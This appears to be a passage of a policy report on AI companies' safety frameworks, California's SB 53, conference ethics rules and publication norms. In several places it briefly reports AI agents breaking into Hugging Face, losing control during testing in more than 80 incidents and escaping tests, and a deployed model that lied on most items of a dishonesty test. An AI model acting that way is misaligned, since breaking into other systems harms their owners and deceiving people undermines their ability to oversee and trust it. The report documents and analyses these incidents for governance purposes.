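Version 3.0 also gives more weight to marginal risk, the danger that a release adds beyond what rivals' models already pose. Suppose five developers have models that are equally useful to a terrorist. Each can truthfully argue that withholding its own model would change little, because the terrorist could use one of the other four. If all five act on this argument, all five models stay on sale. Anthropic needs approval from its board and its trust in such cases, which is a partial check, but only an agreement or a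 law covering all five companies could solve the problem.

### A delay without a promise

Anthropic delayed training its next model even though it had dropped its pause commitment nine months earlier. In September, Amodei had argued that the industry must slow the improvement of AI capabilities. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

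Anthropic wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from developing models to alignment and related projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

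The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the effect on AI progress will be small. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in the group's model, dangerous capabilities arrive a median of two to three days later, though the forecasters suspect this is slightly too low. The delay affects one training run while other research continues.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. According to Lifland, continuing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model and estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. These figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI speeds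 up its own development, but they suggest that a less dramatic rule, applied repeatedly, can slow progress more than a single well-publicized delay.

The forecasts cover only when capabilities arrive, but the delay could have other benefits. Six weeks of work by 100 more people might prevent a theft of the model weights even if the next model arrives almost on time. That will depend on what they finish by January, and outsiders will need to see some evidence of what was finished.

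So a company can delay training without a binding promise. OpenAI also did this, pausing training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face (Kahn 2026). By contrast, Anthropic's assessment of its old policy mentions no pause caused by its commitment to pause. This is weak evidence against such commitments, because Anthropic was able to put ASL-3 safeguards in place and so may never have been required to pause.

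A voluntary delay also gives outsiders little to rely on next time, because they learn about it after the company has decided and can't tell what would have made the company wait longer or not wait at all. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit for AI standards, made this point about earlier slowdowns at Anthropic. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. For the January restart, Anthropic could have published the security and alignment tests it must pass before training begins. This would be another if-then commitment, but it might be easier to keep because it would cover only one model and a few weeks.

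### Silent revisions

When Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in version 3.0, it explained the change publicly and at length, and critics responded within days. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, asked how many other changes companies make to their frameworks without clearly telling anyone.

He collected every public version he could find of twelve developers' frameworks. Only seven developers had published more than one labelled version. Across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from those seven, he traced 710 commitments and recorded whether each had stayed the same, become stronger or weaker, moved to another document, disappeared or been added. He counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result.

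Zhu then compared each material change with the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. Three examples show how he classified them:

- **Announced:** Meta's changelog stated that its measure for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
- **Partly announced:** Microsoft's changelog mentioned "adjusting" how often it would discuss improving its framework, but not that the interval had grown from six months to twelve.
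- **Silent:** OpenAI removed a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access to its models for testing, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this.

His main measure is the silent revision rate, which he calculates in two ways. The strict standard counts a partly announced change as silent, because a reader still has to work out what changed. The lenient standard counts only changes that the account doesn't point to at all. Six companies published an account of at least one traced revision, and those revisions contained 392 material changes:

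Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes = (118 + 134) ÷ 392 ≈ 64%

Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes = 118 ÷ 392 ≈ 30%

Companies fully identified about 36% of the changes, vaguely indicated another 34%, and left out 30%. These figures exclude xAI, the seventh company, because it published no account of any of its four traced revisions.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
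|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to the 2026 version | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Long explanations didn't help readers much in finding what had changed. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words but didn't mention that the company had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, shows changes much better. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions, but not for version 3.0. Zhu traced one of these redlines and found that it marked all five material changes, two of which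 the accompanying prose didn't fully identify.

Zhu also found that 75% of material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. When the 173 commitments that companies added are counted too, these changes make up just under half of all material changes. Many frameworks therefore gained new commitments while existing ones were weakened. Google DeepMind, for example, once described a dangerous speed-up in AI research as progress at about twice the 2020–2024 rate. The next version of its framework replaced this with acceleration from "historical rates", and the company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its definitions.

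Companies left out weakenings altogether about as often as strengthenings. On the lenient standard, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. The main difference was that companies described weakenings more vaguely, so on the strict standard 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu doesn't infer any intent to mislead.

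### How far to trust the coding

Deciding whether a changelog identifies a change takes judgement, and AI supplied much of it. A Claude model, made by Anthropic, coded the commitments first. Zhu then reviewed a third of them individually, had the model repeat the exercise three times, and re-examined all 249 cases where any repeat disagreed with his codes. These checks lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%.

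Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 and agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and in which direction they went. Their agreement with him on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent was about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were over whether a change was fully or only partly announced, the distinction the strict rate depends on. The two models' strict rates on the sample were 52% and 55%, against Zhu's 58%.

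Zhu was the only human coder, and the models used all came from one family, so they may make the same mistakes. They might also code Anthropic's documents more leniently than its rivals', though nobody has checked. The strict rate falls to 49% when counted by document section instead of by commitment. The exact figures are therefore less certain than the general finding that company accounts omit a great deal or describe it vaguely. Because Zhu has released the documents and instructions, a few human coders could resolve much of this uncertainty with little effort.

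The study measures documents, and what companies do can change in the opposite direction from what their documents say. OpenAI dropped its promise of government access in April 2025, but the following month it began giving the UK AI Security Institute unreleased prototypes to test. A score based on the document alone would have fallen while the testing improved.

### What the laws require

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. They must also send the state regular reports on catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law's protection for employees who report dangers also covers employees of smaller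 frontier developers.

California's lawmakers chose this design partly because they didn't know enough to write detailed safety rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the law leaves companies to design their own practices and publish evidence about them, while giving government bodies some power to check. Lawmakers should then be able to use the better evidence to improve the law. Politics also shaped the design. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and broader bill, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53.

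New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It was due to take effect only in January 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it gives companies a recognised way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories must maintain a safety framework, assess it at least once a year and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed.

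None of these rules clearly requires a company to list every commitment it has changed. Zhu thinks a vague changelog could satisfy both the Californian and the European requirements, and proposes requiring companies to list each material change and its direction. This would take little work, since the people revising a document already know what they edited or can compare the two versions with software.

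### The first compliance documents

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a campaign group, considers it much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework defines risk levels but attaches no binding safeguards to them. It is legally enforceable, while Anthropic follows the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntarily.

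The compliance framework's one advantage is that it commits Anthropic to publish a changelog as well as a justification, which is more than California requires. But Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions from its website, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

xAI also replaced a specific promise with a more general one. Its August 2025 framework set a limit on dishonesty, under which xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher recounts that a week later the company released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit didn't apply to coding models. By June 2026 the framework had replaced the numerical limit with general criteria for acceptable risk. A regulator would find it much harder to show that a company had broken those.

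A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises can encourage them to make promises they can hardly break, but Zhu's data don't show companies rushing to do so. The share of changes that weakened commitments was 78% in versions published before SB 53 took effect and 72% in later ones. The strict silent rate rose from 60% to 67%, but with so few revisions, neither change is strong evidence about the law's effect.

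### Alleged breaches and enforcement

The first serious test came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI classed the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that the company had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods. It told Nolan (2026) that it was confident it complied with SB 53.

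Adler and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz both thought the wording was clear. But no independent body decides such disputes before a release, so OpenAI's interpretation prevailed. Google had a similar dispute that month. It had promised in its framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When it released an update that more than doubled a model's score on a difficult reasoning test, it first pointed to evaluations of the earlier model. It later said it had run more, but didn't publish them.

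Even a successful case might not deter much. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and Gallagher puts OpenAI's valuation at $730 billion. That is proportionally like fining someone with $1 million about $1.40. Bad publicity or a court order would probably worry the company more.

The most important enforcement action so far seems to rest on laws older than SB 53. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists claims of unfair competition and public nuisance but mentions none under SB 53. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, the surrender of related profits, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. It alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more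 than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

OpenAI responded to California's lawsuit by saying that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem and that the suit singles OpenAI out (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since the attack.

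SB 53 didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law defines critical safety incidents mostly by death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the attack hurt nobody. This is a serious gap in a law meant to produce evidence about risk, because near misses are often the best warning of something worse. Lawmakers could close it by also requiring reports whenever a model escapes a test or enters someone else's systems.

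The suit may still make safety promises matter more. Bonta argues that OpenAI's public statements about safety were deceptive, and if a court agrees, companies could face liability for promises that no AI law required them to make. Some might then test more carefully to keep their promises, though their lawyers might also advise them to say less about safety.

### Why the effect on practice is hard to measure

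SB 53 had been in force for eleven months by early December 2026, and most large developers had published frameworks before it took effect. To measure the law's effect, researchers would need a baseline from 2025 and a comparison group, but the law covers nearly all the leading American developers. The Hugging Face attack is also a confounder because it gave every developer a strong reason to improve.

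A better study might compare practices that a law requires with ones it doesn't, within the same companies. SB 53, for instance, requires reports to the state but sets no minimum time for outside testing. If disclosure improved after January 2026 while testing time stayed the same, the law probably affected companies' disclosures more than their safety practices.

Some advocates of transparency laws already want stricter rules. Amodei had argued for starting with transparency because it would provide the evidence for stricter rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objected that this was too slow for someone who expected powerful AI within one or two years. In his November essay, Amodei proposed compulsory testing, outside evaluators inside every frontier developer, and limits on the pace of development. He also wants governments to be able to block training or release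 when the risk is unacceptable, much as Anthropic was supposed to do with its own models under its old policy.

Published policies have most clearly led Anthropic to build safeguards against biological and chemical misuse, and several developers to disclose more about how they judge risk. They seem to work best when they describe a safeguard in detail before anyone needs it and a single company can afford to build it. The laws have mainly produced documents and reports, and there is no publicly known case of them delaying a model. A company whose policy is failing still publishes it and may even add to it, but removes the numbers from its thresholds, turns required safeguards into recommendations, and commits to less in the legally enforceable version than in the one it publicizes.

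## Conference requirements and publication norms

Companies write their own safety policies, but researchers must follow a conference's rules to publish there. NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious machine learning conferences, received more than 9,000 papers in 2020 and accepted 1,898. A paper there can establish a young researcher's career, so the organisers can ask a good deal of authors. That year they asked every author to write about the work's effects on society, and a year later they changed the rule. Researchers can study these changes as a rough natural experiment, though without a comparison group. Over 16% of the accepted papers had an author from Google or another Alphabet company, so the rule reached at least some frontier developers.

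### A required paragraph

The 2020 rule required a statement of the work's broader impact, covering possible harms as well as benefits. The organisers asked reviewers to check it but said they wouldn't reject a paper because of the statement alone.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all the accepted papers. They averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. In about 10% of papers, the authors opted out, often by writing "not applicable", which the rules allowed for very theoretical work. Some authors took the exercise seriously, and the longest statement, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, ran to 4,337 words.

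*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) is a close reading of 300 of the statements. It examines whether researchers expected good or bad effects, how specific and certain they were, and what they proposed to do. The topics ranged from privacy and jobs to the environment. In *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), Hullman described many statements as fairly vacuous because they mentioned privacy or fairness without engaging with existing research on either.

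Authors had little reason to put more effort into their broader impact statements. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers, about three-quarters of whom had submitted a paper. Most spent less than two hours on the statement, and more than 75% of those who submitted believed reviewers hadn't considered it at all. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." The survey was small and open to anyone, so the percentages are rough.

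In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the required statement with a checklist whose questions included whether authors had discussed negative impacts. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched the accepted papers for such discussions.

| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact statement | Required | Encouraged |
| Accepted papers with one | About 90% | 33% |
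| Median length | 136 words | 113 words in the main text |
| Rejection on ethical grounds alone | Ruled out | Possible |

The requirement evidently produced most of the statements, since about two-thirds of papers had none once authors could choose. The statements that authors still wrote weren't much more practical. Of the 231 statements from 2021 that Liu and colleagues studied, 26 proposed a way to reduce harm and only five described one that the authors had put in place. Those authors might have taken these steps without any rule.

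None of these studies shows that the statement changed anyone's research. They analysed text or surveyed authors' opinions, and nobody compared the research itself before and after the rule. A commenter on Hullman's post suggested letting a random half of papers omit the statement and looking for differences a year later. NeurIPS could do this fairly easily, since it already runs randomised experiments on its review process.

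### Ethics review

Ethics review gives organisers more power because they can make acceptance depend on a specific change. In 2020, the conference sent 13 technically strong papers to ethics advisers after reviewers raised concerns. It rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their impact statement or removed problematic data, according to Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*.

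NeurIPS expanded the process the next year. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Samy Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The organisers set ethical conditions for accepting eight papers and eventually accepted all eight. They rejected a ninth because its authors couldn't realistically make the necessary changes in time. This is reasonable evidence that a conference can change a paper by withholding acceptance, but the nine cases were only about one in a thousand submissions.

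Liu and colleagues read 96 public ethics reviews. Reviewers recommended adding material in two-thirds of them and removing something in 6%. In one of the more substantial cases, authors agreed to replace a dataset whose creators had withdrawn it. The reviews of 215 rejected papers weren't public and may have included requests for bigger changes.

Whether a paper received an ethics review depended heavily on luck. In 2021 NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two separate committees. One flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but they agreed on only three. Late in the process, the organisers also had to search for withdrawn datasets because reviewers had missed papers that used them.

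The best evidence on whether ethics flags change research comes from ICLR, another leading conference, which publishes its reviews of rejected papers. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) compares the original and later public versions of 446 papers that received an ethics flag and were rejected or withdrawn.

| What changed in response to the concern | Papers |
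|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 (49%) |
| Mainly the wording | 153 (34%) |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 (17%) |

Some changes in the 76 papers were worthwhile, such as removing personal identifiers, obtaining consent and adding safety evaluations. But authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection. One author told the researchers that peer reviews are "mostly to filter out papers".

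The 17% figure could overstate the flags' effect, because some authors would have made the same changes anyway. It could also understate it, since the study can't include authors who abandoned a project because of a flag. And some flags probably deserved no response. At NeurIPS in 2021, neither reviewer saw an ethical issue in about 35% of the flagged papers that had two ethics reviews. If the same share of the ICLR flags were mistaken, and the 76 papers were all flagged correctly, about 26% of the valid flags led to a change in the research.

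Nishi and colleagues want authors to tell the next conference they submit to, confidentially, about earlier ethics flags and how they responded. This would give authors a reason to keep their concessions. Nishi and colleagues also recommend reviewing projects before the experiments are finished, much as Stanford's funding review does.

### Submitting code

NeurIPS also wanted authors to publish their code so that others could check results. In 2019 it began to expect, but not require, code with accepted papers that presented experiments with a new algorithm. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) compared NeurIPS 2019 with NeurIPS 2018 and with ICML, another large conference.

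| Conference | Policy on code | With code at submission | With code in the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | Authors may submit it | Not given | Under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | Highly encouraged, and considered in decisions | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Expected but not required | 40% | 74.4% |

The rise from under 50% to 74.4% in one year is large, but code sharing was already growing. *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* (Zhou, Brunke and colleagues, 2023) found that the share of papers with code at least doubled between 2016 and 2021 at major machine learning, robotics and control conferences. Doubling over five years means growth of about 15% a year, which would have taken NeurIPS from 50% to about 57%. The policy may explain much of the remaining increase, though policies like this one also contributed to the trend.

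Authors may also have overstated what they shared. Reviewers confirmed only 71.5% of authors' claims that they had provided code at submission. If the final figure was equally inflated, the true rate would be about 53%, and it might hardly have risen. Reviewers may have missed some of the code, so this estimate is probably too pessimistic.

Even with these doubts, encouragement seems to have worked better for code sharing than for impact statements. When NeurIPS merely encouraged each, about three-quarters of accepted papers reported code and one-third discussed societal impact. A likely reason is that anyone can open a link and see whether the code is there, but a reviewer can't tell whether a thoughtful paragraph affected the research. Ease can't explain the difference, since preparing code usually takes longer than writing a paragraph.

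Authors also gain from sharing code. In 2019, reviewers gave higher scores to papers with code. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, found that papers with code received more than twice as many citations on average, although better papers may be more likely to come with code. Authors who describe their paper's dangers honestly get no such reward and might receive an ethics flag.

It is less clear that authors share code because it gets papers accepted. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) found nearly equal acceptance rates with and without code at language-processing conferences, and NeurIPS asked for code only after acceptance. But authors may act on what they think reviewers want, and in 3,881 reports in 2019, reviewers wished for code that wasn't there. The stronger evidence for tying a requirement to acceptance is that all eight conditionally accepted papers got in, whereas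 17% of ICLR papers had changes to their methods or procedures after reviewers had lost their influence. However, the organisers had chosen conditions that authors could meet, so this comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the conditions.

Authors can meet a requirement that is easy to check without achieving its purpose. Raff (2022), in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, argues that a ticked box for attached code is little evidence that anyone can reproduce the results. Pineau and colleagues likewise had no conclusive evidence that the reproducibility programme had improved the quality of papers. A conference that wanted safer research could ask for a more direct measure of safety, such as the results of a misuse test that reviewers can rerun. Medical journals also set conditions for publication when they refuse trials that researchers didn't register in advance.

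### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS has kept the checklist but made little use of its power to reject papers. Under its checklist guidelines, a paper without one faces rejection before review, but answering "no" to a question is typically not a reason to reject, according to the NeurIPS *Main Track Handbook* (2026). Authors still don't need to include an impact section. Ethics reviewers only advise, and rejections on ethical grounds are rare, according to NeurIPS's 2026 call for ethics reviewers.

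Critics think the checklist encourages box-ticking. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) calls it long and tedious, and argues that it makes researchers see ethics as bureaucracy. ICML brought back a required statement, but authors can comply in a few seconds because, as Hullman points out, ICML gave them a ready-made sentence saying that their work has many potential consequences, none of which need highlighting.

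The number of ethics flags isn't a good measure of progress either. In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2023 Ethics Review Process* (NeurIPS, 2023), the organisers took a fall in the overall flag rate, from 4.37% to 3.77%, as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. But they had begun requiring main-track reviewers to name a specific concern, and in 2022, 80 of the main track's 362 flags came without one. Without those 80, the main track's rate rose from about 2.7% to 3.2%.

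Some newer requirements are easier to check. Researchers who submit datasets to NeurIPS must now include machine-readable information about responsible use, according to a conference post carried by Feedbagel. NeurIPS's May 2026 newsletter also announced that a long-running challenge, in which researchers try to reproduce published results, would become an official track. Computer security conferences go further, and *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) lists six that can reject papers for breaking their ethics rules. One of them, USENIX, requires a titled ethics section that covers who might be affected, the benefits and harms, and the mitigations.

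Hicsonmez and colleagues found that the share of papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five leading conferences they studied, including NeurIPS, and had been falling since 2023 at two of them. They list companies' reluctance to disclose their work among the usual reasons for missing code. If conferences expect code sharing but don't enforce it, companies may stop sharing once it helps their competitors too much.

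Sharing less could be good when research is dangerous. In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS asks authors to make code and model weights accessible for outside scrutiny, but also to release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards. The handbook doesn't explain how to weigh these requests against each other. AI developers have argued about this problem since at least 2019.

### GPT-2's staged release

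In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs from a short prompt. OpenAI published a paper about GPT-2 but withheld the full model, saying people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released increasingly large versions over the next nine months, a practice called staged release.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version available (parameters are the numbers a model learns) |
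|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion, the full model |

Releasing the model in stages gave OpenAI and its partners time to study the risks. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of ten. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, so the last increase in size made the text only slightly more convincing. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That could mean that the caution worked or that the danger had been small.

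Many researchers disliked the decision. Anima Anandkumar, who then led machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and preventing others from reproducing its work. Some suspected a publicity stunt, and others objected that any well-funded group could build its own copy. In August two computer science graduates of Brown University built and published one, estimating that the training would cost about $50,000. OpenAI's restriction had therefore kept a model of that size from the public for about six months.

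Other developers followed OpenAI's example unevenly. The largest version of Grover, a model that could write and detect fake news, was at first available only to researchers who applied. Salesforce published a model slightly larger than GPT-2 in full that September. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had been trying to copy GPT-2, decided not to publish his version after discussing it with OpenAI and others. Because he had no product to protect, his decision is a small but clear example of a norm changing a developer's behavior.

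### From open weights to restricted findings

In 2020, OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an online service and kept the weights private. Its main stated reasons were that the revenue would pay for research, that smaller organisations could use a model too expensive for them to run themselves, and that OpenAI could cut off customers who misused it. All three were probably true, which makes it hard to tell how much the concern about misuse mattered. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size and training methods, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications".

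Other companies became more open. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and someone leaked them online within about a week. That July, Meta let the public download the next version. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a strong reasoning model in January 2025, and OpenAI released open-weight models again that August. Before that release, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate what an attacker might do with the weights.

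Moonshot, another Chinese company, tried to make its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous by removing material on cyberattacks from its training, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over its predecessor's 33%. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026, and anyone who downloads them can try to train the missing skills back in.

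Alibaba, long a major publisher of open models, withheld the weights of its new Qwen4-Max that month. Anthropic, which doesn't publish the weights of its main models, also restricted paid access by delaying Mythos and pausing general releases in November.

Developers are also restricting access to discoveries that their models make. On 5 December 2026, in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the two companies said they had limited access to certain findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They had told the US government about weaknesses in cryptography, which protects data and communications, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They didn't announce a pause in their research.

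That December, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made a version of the GPT-2 critics' argument. She supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing research, because nobody can assume that a discovery will stay within one country or a few companies. If she is right, the restriction mainly gives others time to replace vulnerable systems, and its value depends on how quickly they do.

### Safety or commercial secrecy

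A company that withholds something for safety reasons may also be protecting a trade secret. One way to separate the motives is to look for cases where they would lead to different behaviour.

| | Of little use to competitors | Very useful to competitors |
|---|---|---|
| **Little danger to the public** | Both motives predict publication | Only secrecy predicts withholding |
| **Serious danger to the public** | Only a safety norm predicts withholding | Both motives predict withholding |

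GPT-4's training methods belong in the right-hand column, so withholding them is at best weak evidence of a safety norm. The cryptographic findings are better evidence, because an attack on encryption would do little to help a rival build a better chatbot, though it might bring prestige to the company that published it. That same week, on 30 November, Anthropic published some of its cryptographic work in four papers on a newer kind of encryption. They included an attack that a panel of cryptographers judged not to break the current US standards. If the company published the less dangerous results and withheld the more dangerous ones, commercial secrecy can't easily explain the difference.

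Government pressure might change what AI developers publish. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) describes a request from the National Security Agency to pause cryptography research and limit further work to a small team. The companies may have restricted their findings partly because officials wanted them to. Outsiders can't judge how dangerous the withheld findings are.

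Safety also seems to have motivated Moonshot, since a company that publishes its weights gives up much of its secrecy anyway, and the change lowered a score that Moonshot could have advertised. The company may also have wanted to avoid trouble with regulators. Commercial secrecy looks more important in the case of GPT-3. OpenAI still didn't release the model's weights after an international research project published BLOOM, an open model of about the same size, in 2022. By then, withholding them could have prevented little misuse.

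This suggests a test that someone could begin now. Each developer would give an independent body a confidential list of the models, methods and findings that the developer had considered publishing in the past year. Experts would rate each item's danger and its value to competitors without knowing which items the developer had withheld. If danger predicted the developer's decisions better than value to competitors did, a safety norm would be the better explanation. The body would also record any government requests to withhold items, so that it didn't attribute those decisions to a safety norm.

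It could then check whether companies publish what they withheld for safety once the danger has passed. For example, after banks and governments have replaced a vulnerable kind of encryption, a company that withheld an attack on it for safety should be willing to publish the attack, and would need another reason to keep refusing. The same check works for models whose capabilities anyone can already get from an open rival.

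Conference requirements have changed what authors write and probably how often they share code, but they have changed the research itself in only a small share of the cases studied. They work best when acceptance depends on a specific fix that someone can verify. When they fail, authors paste in a standard sentence or drop a promised change from the next version of the paper. Publication norms have delayed releases and kept some dangerous findings private, and they work best while few other groups can reproduce the work. They fail when another group releases a copy or the developer keeps citing safety long after the danger has passed.

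## What reforms in biomedical research changed

AI conference organisers began trying to influence research through impact statements and ethics reviews around 2020. Biomedical researchers have had binding rules for decades, so there is more evidence from their field on which kinds of pressure work and how long the effects last. Medical journals made researchers register clinical trials, biologists paused some genetic experiments until they had agreed on precautions, and Congress made ethics review compulsory for much research on people.

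| Reform | Lever | Behaviour to measure | Time it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering trials | Leading journals refuse unregistered trials | Entering a trial in a public registry | One year from announcement to deadline |
| Reporting trial results | A law with fines that the regulator hasn't yet imposed | Posting results within a year | Ten years from the law to clear rules; compliance is still incomplete |
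| Containing recombinant DNA research | An appeal by leading scientists, then conditions on federal grants | Postponing risky experiments, then taking set precautions | Almost no time for the pause; two years for the guidelines |
| Reviewing research on people | Conditions on federal grants | Getting approval before starting | Two years from the scandal to the law |

### How unregistered trials mislead

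A company could once choose not to publish a clinical trial if it disliked the result, and outsiders might never learn that the trial had taken place. If a company ran 20 trials of a useless drug, one of them would probably look like a success by chance. Doctors who read about only that trial would think the drug worked.

Researchers could also hide a bad result inside a published paper. A heart trial might measure deaths, strokes and blood pressure, among other things. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of seeming to work on any one measure. If researchers try ten unrelated measures, the chance that it seems to work on at least one is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). They could then write the paper as if the trial had been designed to test that measure.

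Registration makes it easier to catch researchers who leave a trial unpublished or change its primary outcome (the main measure of success). Researchers enter the trial in a public database before enrolling the first patient. *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* lists what the entry must contain, including the treatment, the target number of patients and the primary outcome. Anyone can later check whether the trial produced a paper and whether the paper reports the same primary outcome.

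From 1997, American law required the registration of some trials of drugs for serious conditions, and the government opened a registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. The bigger push came from a committee of editors of leading medical journals. *The ICMJE and URM* recounts that they announced in September 2004 that they would stop publishing unregistered trials. Researchers had to register new trials from July 2005 and had until 13 September 2005 to register trials already under way.

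### What the journals' rule changed

*Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) reports that the number of records rose from 13,153 before the deadline to 22,714 after it, in less than five months. The figures below exclude studies that only observed patients.

| Who registered the trial | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 |
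| Companies | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |

This is unusually good evidence that a rule changed behaviour. Registrations spiked in the weeks around the deadline. The rise was steepest among universities and foundations, which had registered very few trials before, and smallest among federal agencies, which had already registered thousands. The 1997 law didn't cover 45% of the trials that companies added, compared with 4% of those they had registered by May, so the law can't explain all of the increase.

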